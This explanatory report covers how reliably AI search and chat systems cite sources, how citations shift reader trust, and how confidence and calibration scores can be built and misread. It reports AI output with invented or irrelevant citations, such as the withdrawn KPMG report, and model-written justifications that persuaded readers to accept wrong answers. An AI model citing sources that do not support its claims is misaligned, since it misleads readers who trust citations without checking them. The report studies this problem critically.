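GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they were meant to support. It labelled 12 as supporting the claim, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. One claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway company apparently relied on a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. Another source, about the telecoms company KPN, uses "agents" to mean human staff. Accurate references did no better than garbled ones in this small sample, with one of the 5 accurate references fully supporting its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones.

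The bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service complained to the Financial Times that KPMG's report had misdescribed how they use AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The newspaper also verified GPTZero's findings, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. KPMG withdrew the report. The case can't show how common such reports are, because GPTZero found this one through an automated search for invented references.

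### Why the rates differ so much

The two studies examined Google's AI Overviews six months apart. One found support for 94.8 per cent of health claims, and the other for an estimated 56.7 per cent of cited health statements. Google may have changed the product in between, but the studies also measured different things.

Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, and the typical health overview cited 11 pages. Agnoli and colleagues tested a statement only against the pages cited for it. If an overview takes a dose from one of its cited pages but cites a different one for it, and that page doesn't give the dose, the claim passes the first test but fails the second. A reader who checks the page cited for the dose won't find it there.

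Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, which might explain part of the gap. Their own data offer limited evidence for this, since the classifier found support for 52.2 per cent of statements in answers to the simplest questions and 46.3 per cent in answers to the most complex. The choice of checker also matters, but the correction for HallOumi's strictness should already have removed much of that effect. Neither study applied both methods to the same overviews, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

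An audit's result can change with its definition of failure, even when the verdicts stay the same. The table shows Agnoli and colleagues' support rate, recalculated from their published counts using the corrected estimate throughout.

| What the rate covers | Share supported |
|---|---|
| Cited statements that the classifier could check | 57% |
| The same, plus cited statements with an unreadable page, counted as failures | 47% |
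| Statements that the classifier could check, plus uncited factual statements, counted as failures | 40% |

The metric in the last row is closest to the citation recall that Liu and colleagues measured in 2023, which was 51.5 per cent. Compared with that figure, the 57 per cent in the top row would suggest a small improvement, and the last row would suggest a decline. Neither comparison is a sound measure of progress, because the questions and products also differ.

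The measured rate of support depends on the size of the unit, because longer units are harder to support in full. In the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, 89 per cent of claims were supported. If failures were independent, a sentence containing three claims would be fully supported with probability 0.89³, or about 70 per cent, and an overview containing 13 claims with probability 0.89¹³, or about 22 per cent. In fact, 41.9 per cent of the overviews had no failed claims, partly because failures cluster in some overviews and partly because some overviews are short.

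Audits also differ in how they treat partial support and uncertainty. Xu and colleagues accepted claims that the sources supported only in broader terms, whereas Liu and colleagues required full support for a sentence to count towards recall. Onweller and colleagues counted uncertainty as failure.

An audit's results can depend on the questions it uses. Trending searches are often about sports results and celebrities, and news pages state the answers plainly. More than half of the searches Xu and colleagues ran were about sports. Essay questions and research tasks require combining sources, and often no single page contains the conclusion. The subject can also matter. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, with questions from 32 fields, 17.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare failed to open, compared with 4.0 per cent on mathematics.

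Companies replace their models every few months, so most published rates describe products that people no longer use. None of these audits reports figures for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may well cite better, but newer versions did not always score higher in the comparison by Onweller and colleagues. Claude Sonnet's fact-check score rose from 51.8 per cent for version 4.5 to 58.7 per cent for version 4.6, but Claude Opus fell from 76.8 to 54.2 per cent between those versions, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

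## How readers respond to citations

Auditors check whether the cited pages support an answer's claims. Most readers don't open those pages, but the citation markers can still change how much they trust the answer.

### Relevant and random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 study in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences.

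The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one or five. Each citation was a numeral that showed a web address only when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant pages played no part in producing the answer, because the software searched for them afterwards.

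| Citations shown | Average trust | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Readers rated answers with citations significantly higher than answers without, but they rated answers with five citations no higher than answers with one. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, citations added 0.394 points to an answer's rating, and answers with random citations scored 0.268 points lower than answers with relevant ones.

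According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random. The final comparison doesn't establish this, because it covers only the random citations that participants checked. Answers with those citations averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with none, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.38). The paper reports no direct test covering all the random citations, most of which nobody checked.

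The published numbers give two rough estimates of how random citations affected trust. Subtracting one regression figure from the other puts answers with random citations 0.13 points above answers with none. The second estimate starts from the average for all cited answers, which was 8.14. If those with random citations scored 0.268 below the rest, they averaged about 7.99, or 0.26 above answers without citations. Random citations may well have raised trust a little, but the evidence is weak.

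The gap between random and relevant citations is also uncertain. The two looked identical until participants moved the mouse over them, which participants did for only about 10 per cent of cited answers. If checking explained the whole gap, each check of a random citation would have to have lowered the score by nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for cited answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the groups or their questions.

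The regression makes such differences look more certain than they are, because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave about ten. If each person's ratings were correlated at 0.3, the standard errors should be about 1.9 times as large. The effect of having citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between random and relevant citations would not.

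### Broken links in AI search

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine fixed queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They rated each answer on 7-point scales for five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. One group of 785 people saw the answers with reference links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them.

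The links raised the average trust rating by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments, differences this large appeared only 3 and 4 per cent of the time, respectively.

For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also made a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad link (95 per cent interval from about 0.05 lower to 0.01 higher), but the difference was not statistically significant. A single bad link therefore did little to offset the gain in trust from having links.

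The researchers conclude more broadly that references raise trust even when they are invalid. But they changed only one link per answer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every link were bad. It also shows little about irrelevant pages, where the interval runs from about 0.14 lower to 0.12 higher.

One of Google's own answers, to a query about government policy to fight inflation, included raising public spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The researchers left this answer out of the comparison of good and bad links because it was already wrong. Adding the links still raised trust in it significantly, which happened for only three of the nine queries.

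In both experiments, citations raised readers' trust even though their presence was no evidence that an answer was right, because the text was written the same way whether or not readers saw citations. In ordinary use, a citation can be some evidence that a claim is true, but in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's health overviews with citations scored no higher for quality than those without.

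### How often people check

In a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed browsing from March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to let researchers record it. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18 per cent of which produced an AI overview, and 58 per cent of participants made at least one such search. They clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview.

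The true rate of clicking on sources could be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links, and only if the user went there next. They also collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. The study can't show that overviews cause people to click less, although the gap in clicks on search results remained after the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the query.

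People check cited sources more often in experiments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers included three links to real, relevant pages.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking on a cited source | About 1% of visits |
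| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a numeral | 10% of cited answers (193 of 1,976) |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking on a source | 26% of answers with sources |

Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 participants never clicked on a source and 45 did so every time they could. In the one by Ding and colleagues, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. They included 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer, but only 24 of the 96 who saw one. Five citations give readers more to check, but also make it more likely that they will move the mouse over one by accident.

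Page layout has more effect on whether people look at source details than on whether they open the source. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people use a chatbot to research and write a short essay on a controversial topic. When cards with a title and excerpt were always visible, participants each hovered over them about 24 to 27 times, compared with 4 to 5 times when hidden by default. In every layout, participants opened fewer than one source each on average.

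Placing the cards beside the text also increased agreement with the topic's claims, compared with showing no sources. This was one significant result among many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, layout can make an answer more persuasive without improving the evidence.

### Does checking cause distrust?

Ding and colleagues found that people who checked citations reported less trust in the answers. Participants chose whether to check, so those who already trusted the answers less may have been more likely to do so. The abstract describes a decrease in trust when participants checked, which suggests that checking caused the decrease, but the study can't rule out the other explanation.

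The theory behind the experiment predicts this. The researchers draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. On this view, doubt leads a reader to check an answer. A strange answer could also lead a reader both to check it and to rate it low, and habitual sceptics may check more and rate everything lower.

The researchers also compared ratings for the three questions before and after each check and found no significant drop, even when the citation was random. This is some evidence against a lasting loss of trust, although participants who glanced at a web address may not have noticed that the citation was irrelevant.

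Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. Participants who clicked on a source rated the answer's justification at 4.58 out of 7, compared with 5.08 among those who didn't. The researchers point out that people may have clicked because the justification seemed poor, or lowered their rating after reading the source. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that randomly assigns which readers open the source.

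### Do sources and excerpts help readers catch errors?

Citing sources can help readers reject wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that when an AI system gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78 per cent of participants' answers agreed with it if it cited no sources, and 68 per cent if it did. Sources also raised agreement with right answers, from 67 to 73 per cent. Readers who clicked on the sources still got only 37 per cent of questions right when the system was wrong, though this was better than the 24 per cent for readers who saw sources and didn't click.

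Excerpts can also help readers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the answers they saw were wrong. Each participant could consult the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an explanation written by a language model.

| Help available | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
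|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 98% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of answers were wrong. People with excerpts worked faster than people with the full article and caught about as many errors, but they rejected more correct answers. People with explanations accepted nearly every answer, so they missed most of the errors. Because most answers were correct, their overall accuracy was still 81 per cent, not significantly below the 86 per cent for people with the full article.

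The explanations probably did so badly because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one instead. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people judged only 35 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 54 per cent with retrieved passages and 49 per cent with no help. Some said the explanations were convincing because they quoted the passages, even when the quotes or reasoning were wrong.

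The results for excerpts may not apply to subtler errors. One wrong answer in the experiment by Irons and colleagues placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A relevant paragraph could easily reveal that error. Readers would find it harder to notice that an excerpt omits a qualification, such as the one about Aldermoor's northern zone. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were somewhat more accurate than people with excerpts, though the difference was not significant. The researchers excluded people who didn't open the help, so they measured how well excerpts work for people who read them.

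Highlighting can help readers check answers faster without making them more critical. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts it used, and people spent nearly 25 per cent less time checking its answers. They recognised 84 per cent of the right answers as right, but only 55 per cent of the wrong ones as wrong. The researchers found that highlights tended to make people believe an answer was right.

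Highlighting can help readers reject wrong statements when it marks the errors. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people ten statements about visitors to a shopping website, four of them wrong. For some participants, a panel beside each statement showed how the system had calculated the figure. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), ratings of wrong statements averaged −2.17 with the panels and +1.63 without any explanation. Ratings of correct statements averaged +2.79 with the panels and +1.11 without. The interface had already marked the errors in red, so the experiment shows that people heed a warning but does not show whether they would find the errors themselves.

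### Can a few checkers keep a system honest?

Perhaps most readers don't need to check whether the cited sources support an answer's claims. If a few do and complain, the company that provides the model has a reason to fix its citations, which benefits all readers. Even the possibility that someone will check might be enough to make the company fix them.

Readers are most likely to catch a faulty citation when many of them read the same text. If 1,000 people read a report and each has a 1 per cent chance of checking a particular citation, the chance that at least one will check it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. But a chatbot often writes a new answer for each user, so a faulty citation in that answer may have only a 1 per cent chance of being checked.

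Checking a small share of answers could still show that a service's citations are unreliable. If the service gives a million cited answers a day and users check 1 per cent of them, they make 10,000 checks a day, which is plenty. However, someone has to collect the results, and a user who finds a bad citation may not report it.

KPMG's withdrawal of its report on AI agents is some evidence that outside checking has consequences. But the report was public and carried a well-known company's name, and the organisations it misdescribed had a reason to object. People with such a reason rarely see a language model's private answer, such as one about a town's water supply.

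User votes provide evidence against the reply. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users compared answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search and voted for the one they preferred. Across about 12,000 votes, they tended to prefer answers with more citations. This differs from Ding and colleagues' result, perhaps because differences in the number of citations are easier to notice side by side.

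For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether the citations supported the claims. Answers with more citations tended to win, and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285). This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may have had other strengths. But if a company trains or chooses its models using such votes, it may have little incentive to remove irrelevant citations.

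None of these studies tests whether users' checking improves a system's citations over time. A company could test this by making sources easier to open in some of its products, acting on the errors users report, and measuring whether support improves more in those products than in the rest.

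## What a confidence score built from cited support measures

A confidence score could save readers some of this checking if they know what it measures. Google offers developers a tool that compares an answer with supplied texts and returns a support score from 0 to 1. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the score "loosely approximates the fraction of claims" in the answer that the texts support.

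Another Google interface has a field with a number for each cited passage. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.aiplatform v1.types.GroundingSupport* defines it only as a "confidence score of the support references" and doesn't specify what the confidence is in. According to pub.dev's *confidenceScores property*, the field is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and developers should ignore it.

### Three probabilities behind one number

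Suppose an assistant shows "90%" beside the claim that Aldermoor lost 18 per cent of its water to leaks. The number could be the probability that:

- the cited passage supports the claim,
- the claim is true, or
- the model relied on the passage to produce the claim.

These three values can differ widely. If the model copies a misprint from the annual report, the first and third should be close to 1 and the second close to 0. If the model remembers the right figure and then cites a report that agrees, the first two should be close to 1 and the third close to 0.

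A score from an entailment model or a model judge is at best an estimate of the first.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A score is calibrated for an event if the event happens as often as the score implies. Of the claims that score 0.9 for truth, for example, 90 per cent should be true. The event has to be named, because the same scores can be calibrated for one event and not for another. Here are 20 invented claims with two different scores:

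| Score | Claims | Supported | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts claims with similar scores into groups, measures the gap in each group, and weights it by the group's share of all claims:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of claims in the group) × |average score − actual frequency|

For support, this is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.05. For truth, it is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.20. The score is nearly calibrated for support, but as a probability of truth it is too high for the first group and much too low for the second.

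A score can have a low ECE without being useful. Fifteen of the 20 claims are true, so a system that gave every claim 0.75 would have an ECE of zero when measured against truth, but its scores wouldn't help a reader tell which claims to doubt.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. When the outcome is whether a claim is true, the claims scored 0.9 contribute 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70, and those scored 0.4 contribute 7 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 3.00, so the Brier score is 4.70 / 20 = 0.235. Giving every claim 0.75 would lower it to 0.1875. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.4 with 0.7 would give 0.185, only slightly better than the constant, because support hardly separates true claims from false ones in this set.

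The Brier score also gives a system no reason to exaggerate. If a claim has probability b of being true and the system states q, the expected penalty, as Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, write it, is

b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first part is uncertainty that no score can remove. The second is zero only when q equals b.

### From support to truth

Every claim is either supported or not, so the true claims divide into two groups:

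P(true) = P(true and supported) + P(true and not supported)

Each term on the right is the probability of being in the group multiplied by the probability of being true within it:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(not supported) × P(true | not supported)

Suppose the assistant's support score is 0.9 and is well calibrated for support. If 95 per cent of supported claims and 40 per cent of unsupported ones are true, then

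P(true) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895

Now suppose the operator adds unreliable web pages to the collection, and only 70 per cent of supported claims are true:

P(true) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.63 + 0.04 = 0.67

The support score is still 0.9, and still correct as a probability of support, because the checker takes each passage as true.

In the first case, 0.9 is a close estimate of P(true), partly by luck. P(true) minus P(supported) equals the share of claims that are true but unsupported minus the share that are supported but false. Those shares are 4 and 4.5 per cent, so they almost cancel. With the worse sources, they are 4 and 27 per cent.

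### FRANQ: separate estimates for supported and unsupported claims

FRANQ, a method from Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimates each part of this equation. The researchers use "faithful" to mean supported by the retrieved passages, whether or not the model cited them. For each claim in a long answer, the method makes three estimates:

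1. A small model called AlignScore estimates the probability that the passages support the claim.
2. For the case where they do, FRANQ uses the probability that the language model gave the claim's words with the passages in the prompt.
3. For the case where they don't, it runs the same words through the model without the passages and uses that probability instead.

For short answers, the second and third estimates come from sampling several answers and measuring how much they differ.

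A true claim can be worded in many ways, so the model's probability for one wording is not the probability that the claim is true. The researchers therefore adjusted these estimates using claims already labelled true or false. In their main version, they did this separately for supported and unsupported claims. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), measured against whether the claims are true, for answers from Llama 3B Instruct.

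| Score | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore alone | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| FRANQ, no calibration | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| FRANQ, calibrated on all claims together | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| FRANQ, calibrated separately | 0.03 | 0.07 |

On the long answers, AlignScore was well calibrated for support, with an ECE of only 0.05, but badly miscalibrated for truth. Its scores were mostly too low as estimates of truth, because 91 per cent of the claims were true but the passages supported only 37 per cent. Even if every supported claim was true, at least 86 per cent of the unsupported claims must have been true as well. The gap between truth and support would probably be smaller in ordinary answers, because the prompt here had asked the model to take half its details from its own knowledge.

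The ECE of 0.02 is not very impressive, because about 94 per cent of the claims the researchers could verify were true, and a system that gave every claim 0.94 would also have had an ECE near zero. The labels were only about 91 per cent accurate. Calibration did little to help FRANQ tell true claims from false ones in long answers, where its AUROC was 0.65 before calibration and 0.64 to 0.65 after. On short answers, where errors were much more common, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80.

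Fadeeva and colleagues also tested the scores on worse sources by having GPT-4o put plausible errors into half of the passages retrieved for the short questions. They measured how well each score picked out answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. AlignScore got −0.03 and FRANQ got 0.48. However, for this test they had changed FRANQ's estimate for supported claims to one based on the model's memory, which worked best when the passages contained errors. An operator who doesn't know that the sources have got worse would have no reason to make that change.

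### Weighted sums and fitted probabilities

Many systems simply add up signals that seem related to reliability. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, describes a question-answering system that retrieves more passages when its confidence is below 0.6. The score is

confidence = 0.7 × certainty + 0.05 × similarity + 0.25 × spread, cut off at 0 and 1

Certainty is the average probability the model assigned to the words in its answer or, when those probabilities aren't available, the share of three sampled answers that agree. Similarity is how closely the answer matches the passages. Spread is the variance of the passages' relevance scores, which is high when the search clearly separated good passages from bad ones.

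The sum is cut off at 0 and 1, so it falls in the range of a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. In the published code, the variance can't exceed 0.25, so an answer with perfect signals would score at most 0.81. The paper reports a score of 0.83, so the experiments must have used a slightly different calculation.

The score helped to rank answers. With Claude Haiku on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 57.6 per cent of answers scoring at least 0.6 were right, and none of those scoring lower were. In the other three tests, the share right in the upper group ranged from 34.7 to 51.6 per cent. If the score were a calibrated probability, that share would have been at least 60 per cent in all four tests. The grading required an exact match, so "Wichita, Kansas" was marked wrong when the expected answer was "Wichita",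 and the true rates are higher by an unknown amount.

The combined score also did worse than its best component. On TriviaQA, certainty alone had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.733 for the full score. Similarity to the evidence had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Kamthan attributes this to comparing answers of a few words with passages of about a hundred words. Similarity measures resemblance, not entailment, so this result is not evidence against checking whether a source supports the answer.

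To turn such a score into a probability, a developer needs labelled claims that played no part in designing it. FRANQ's calibration uses isotonic regression, which finds the rising step function that best fits the outcomes. Suppose five claims have raw scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the outcomes are false, true, false, true and true. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the method assigns their average to both claims, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Five claims are far too few, since the system would treat any claim scoring above 0.8 as certain to be true. FRANQ's performance levelled off at about 300 labelled claims for long answers and 120 for short ones.

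The labels used to calibrate a confidence score must record the event the score is meant to describe. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) argues that support scores can be interpreted as a risk of error only after they are calibrated against actual correctness. Labels for whether the model relied on a passage are harder to get, because they require experiments such as editing or removing the passage.

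The fitted probabilities also depend on conditions staying the same. A developer who calibrated the Aldermoor assistant while its sources were good would still display 0.895 after the sources got worse, when the correct figure was 0.67.

### What conformal methods promise

Conformal prediction limits how often a procedure fails, without giving a probability for each claim. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use it to choose which passages to show a reader. For a target of 90 per cent, the procedure for supporting passages is:

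1. Collect labelled claims that each have at least one supporting passage among those retrieved. For each claim, record the highest score that an entailment model gives to a supporting passage.
2. Set a cut-off that about 90 per cent of these recorded scores reach.
3. For a new claim, return every passage that reaches the cut-off.

With 19 labelled claims, the cut-off is the 18th highest score. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 19, its best score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of reaching the cut-off, so the returned set contains a supporting passage at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds however good or bad the entailment model is, provided the old and new claims are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference.

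A second set, built the same way, contains passages that refute the claim. One test claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. The method put a version of a Wikipedia paragraph that gave 40,625 cases in the supporting set and a version that gave 40,627 in the refuting set. A reader given both sets would see the conflict, which a single support score would hide.

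On 2,000 claims from VitaminC, a benchmark built from such pairs of edits, the supporting set contained a supporting passage 92.1 per cent of the time, and the refuting set contained a refuting one 92.9 per cent of the time. Readers would have extra passages to check, because the supporting set held 3.3 on average and fewer than half of them supported the claim. With a weaker entailment model, coverage was 87.7 per cent and the sets grew to 6.7 passages. The method also judges whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, but without a guarantee, and the accuracy of this judgement fell from 89.8 to 51.6 per cent with the weaker model.

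The guarantee is also weaker than "90 per cent of claims are true", because an unreliable page can support a false claim and the method would be right to include that claim. The guarantee applies only if the search found a supporting passage. In a small trial with live retrieval, 176 of 194 claims had no such passage, largely because the model had written sentences about missing information. The method still labelled more than half of those 176 as supported.

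The exchangeability assumption can easily fail. On FEVER, another fact-checking benchmark, coverage fell short even though the researchers had calibrated on other FEVER claims. The refuting sets reached only 67.3 per cent, against a target of 80. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, the researchers set a threshold to catch 90 per cent of unsupported citations, using passages from elsewhere in the same paper as examples. The threshold caught only 37 per cent of a harder set, made up of on-topic passages that people had labelled as not supporting the claim. Recalibrating on harder examples restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more citations.

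A similar failure can begin in the search step. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) filtered retrieved text with a conformal cut-off. They expected at least one chunk to pass for about 90 per cent of questions, but on two sets of financial questions the figures were 61 and 76 per cent, because the search often missed the right document. Filtering also made the answers worse. On the first set, the share that a model judge accepted fell from 65 to 50 per cent.

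The method in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) removes claims with low scores so that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is supported. An answer with no claims left counts as a success, so the method can meet this guarantee by leaving very little in its answers. Readers therefore also need to know how much it removed.

### Several citations to one source

A score may also rise with the number of citations. If several sources agree and their errors are independent, the reader can multiply the odds from each source. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 65 per cent of the time. One source in favour makes the odds 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86 to 1. Three independent sources make them 1.86³, or about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. But if a newspaper, a council website and a blog all copied Aldermoor's leakage figure from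 the water company, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability is still 65 per cent.

Most cases fall in between. Shao and colleagues calculated how much weight to give three agreeing reports from one source when each report may also contain its own errors. The last column applies their weights to the example.

| Correlation between reports | Worth this many independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
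|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

For measurements with normally distributed errors, k sources with correlation ρ provide as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, that number never exceeds about 3.3, however many sources the system cites.

Counting websites is a poor way to count evidence, because several can repeat the same source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a model judge to trace each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support. Pages that republish or paraphrase the same press release count as one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that combining evidence reliably requires information about how sources depend on each other, beyond their names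 and stated confidence.

Counting each source only once can also make estimates less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models sets of reports, told them exactly how dependent the reports were, and asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further help. Telling them to use only the first report from each source made both worse when the reports were independent, because it discarded real evidence. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as nearly three separate reports. The instruction improved its answers about copies but worsened those about independent reports. A search engine has a harder task because it must estimate the dependence itself, and web pages often don't state where they got their figures.

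## Experiments on confidence when answers draw on retrieved passages

A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Retrieved passages ought to make that rating more accurate, since a person who looks up a fact can usually tell whether they found it.

Retrieved passages can change both a model's accuracy and the confidence it states. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly from memory and states 70 per cent confidence on average, so that it is overconfident by 40 points. If search raises its accuracy to 60 per cent and its confidence to 90 per cent, its overconfidence falls to 30 points even though its confidence has risen. If poor passages raise its confidence to 90 per cent but leave its accuracy at 30 per cent, its overconfidence grows to 60 points.

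### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question sets, with three Wikipedia passages per question. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 0.41 and 0.58 across the four sets, depending on the model and the search method. It was lowest on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is often right.

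These results include no condition without passages, so they don't show that retrieval caused the overconfidence. A controlled test provides better evidence. The researchers gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two extra passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The table compares the results for each kind of extra passage with the results for the right passage alone.

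| Extra passages | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Support a wrong answer | About the same | Rose most |
| On topic, but don't answer the question | Rose | Rose |
| Irrelevant | Rose | Rose moderately |

When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 31.6 per cent for one model and 35.1 per cent for the other (apparently percentage points). The models were about as confident as when nothing contradicted the correct passage, so they must have been right less often. Their mistakes are understandable because two of the three passages were wrong, but the conflict between passages barely affected their confidence.

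The rise in confidence with irrelevant passages is odder, because a page about pruning roses gives an assistant no reason to be surer of Aldermoor's leakage figure when it already has the annual report containing that figure. Irrelevant passages also made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, and this effect was larger than with passages on the right topic.

### Training a model to judge its passages

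Liu and colleagues propose three rules for a model that answers from passages:

1. If some passages support a wrong answer and so conflict with the right one, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given with no passages.
2. Irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
3. If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory.

To teach these rules, the researchers had each model answer HotpotQA questions several times with different mixtures of passages. The model first judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the set pointed to a consistent answer. The researchers discarded responses with wrong judgements or no reference to the rules. From the rest, they kept the response whose confidence was closest to 100 if the answer was right, or to 0 if it was wrong. This left about 2,000 examples for training.

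The table shows averages over the four models and four datasets, calculated from the published results on constructed sets of passages.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Prompt that includes the three rules | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Training that includes the judgements | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half the reduction in expected calibration error but didn't help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. Training on the answers and confidence figures alone brought no average improvement, so the written judgements about passages seem to matter.

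Training also reduced average ECE on passages from a real search system, from 0.49 to 0.30, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. The paper's headline improvements of 10.9 and 8.0 per cent are reductions in ECE in percentage points, and the second was measured with five passages instead of three.

The first rule is doubtful. Liu and colleagues justify it by arguing that a model can't reliably determine whether external evidence is correct. But the model can't check its memory either, and passages often come with a date or publisher that can help it choose between them. If Aldermoor's water company reports 18 per cent and later corrects this to 21, the model should use the corrected figure. A model following the rule would ignore both documents and give whatever figure it remembers.

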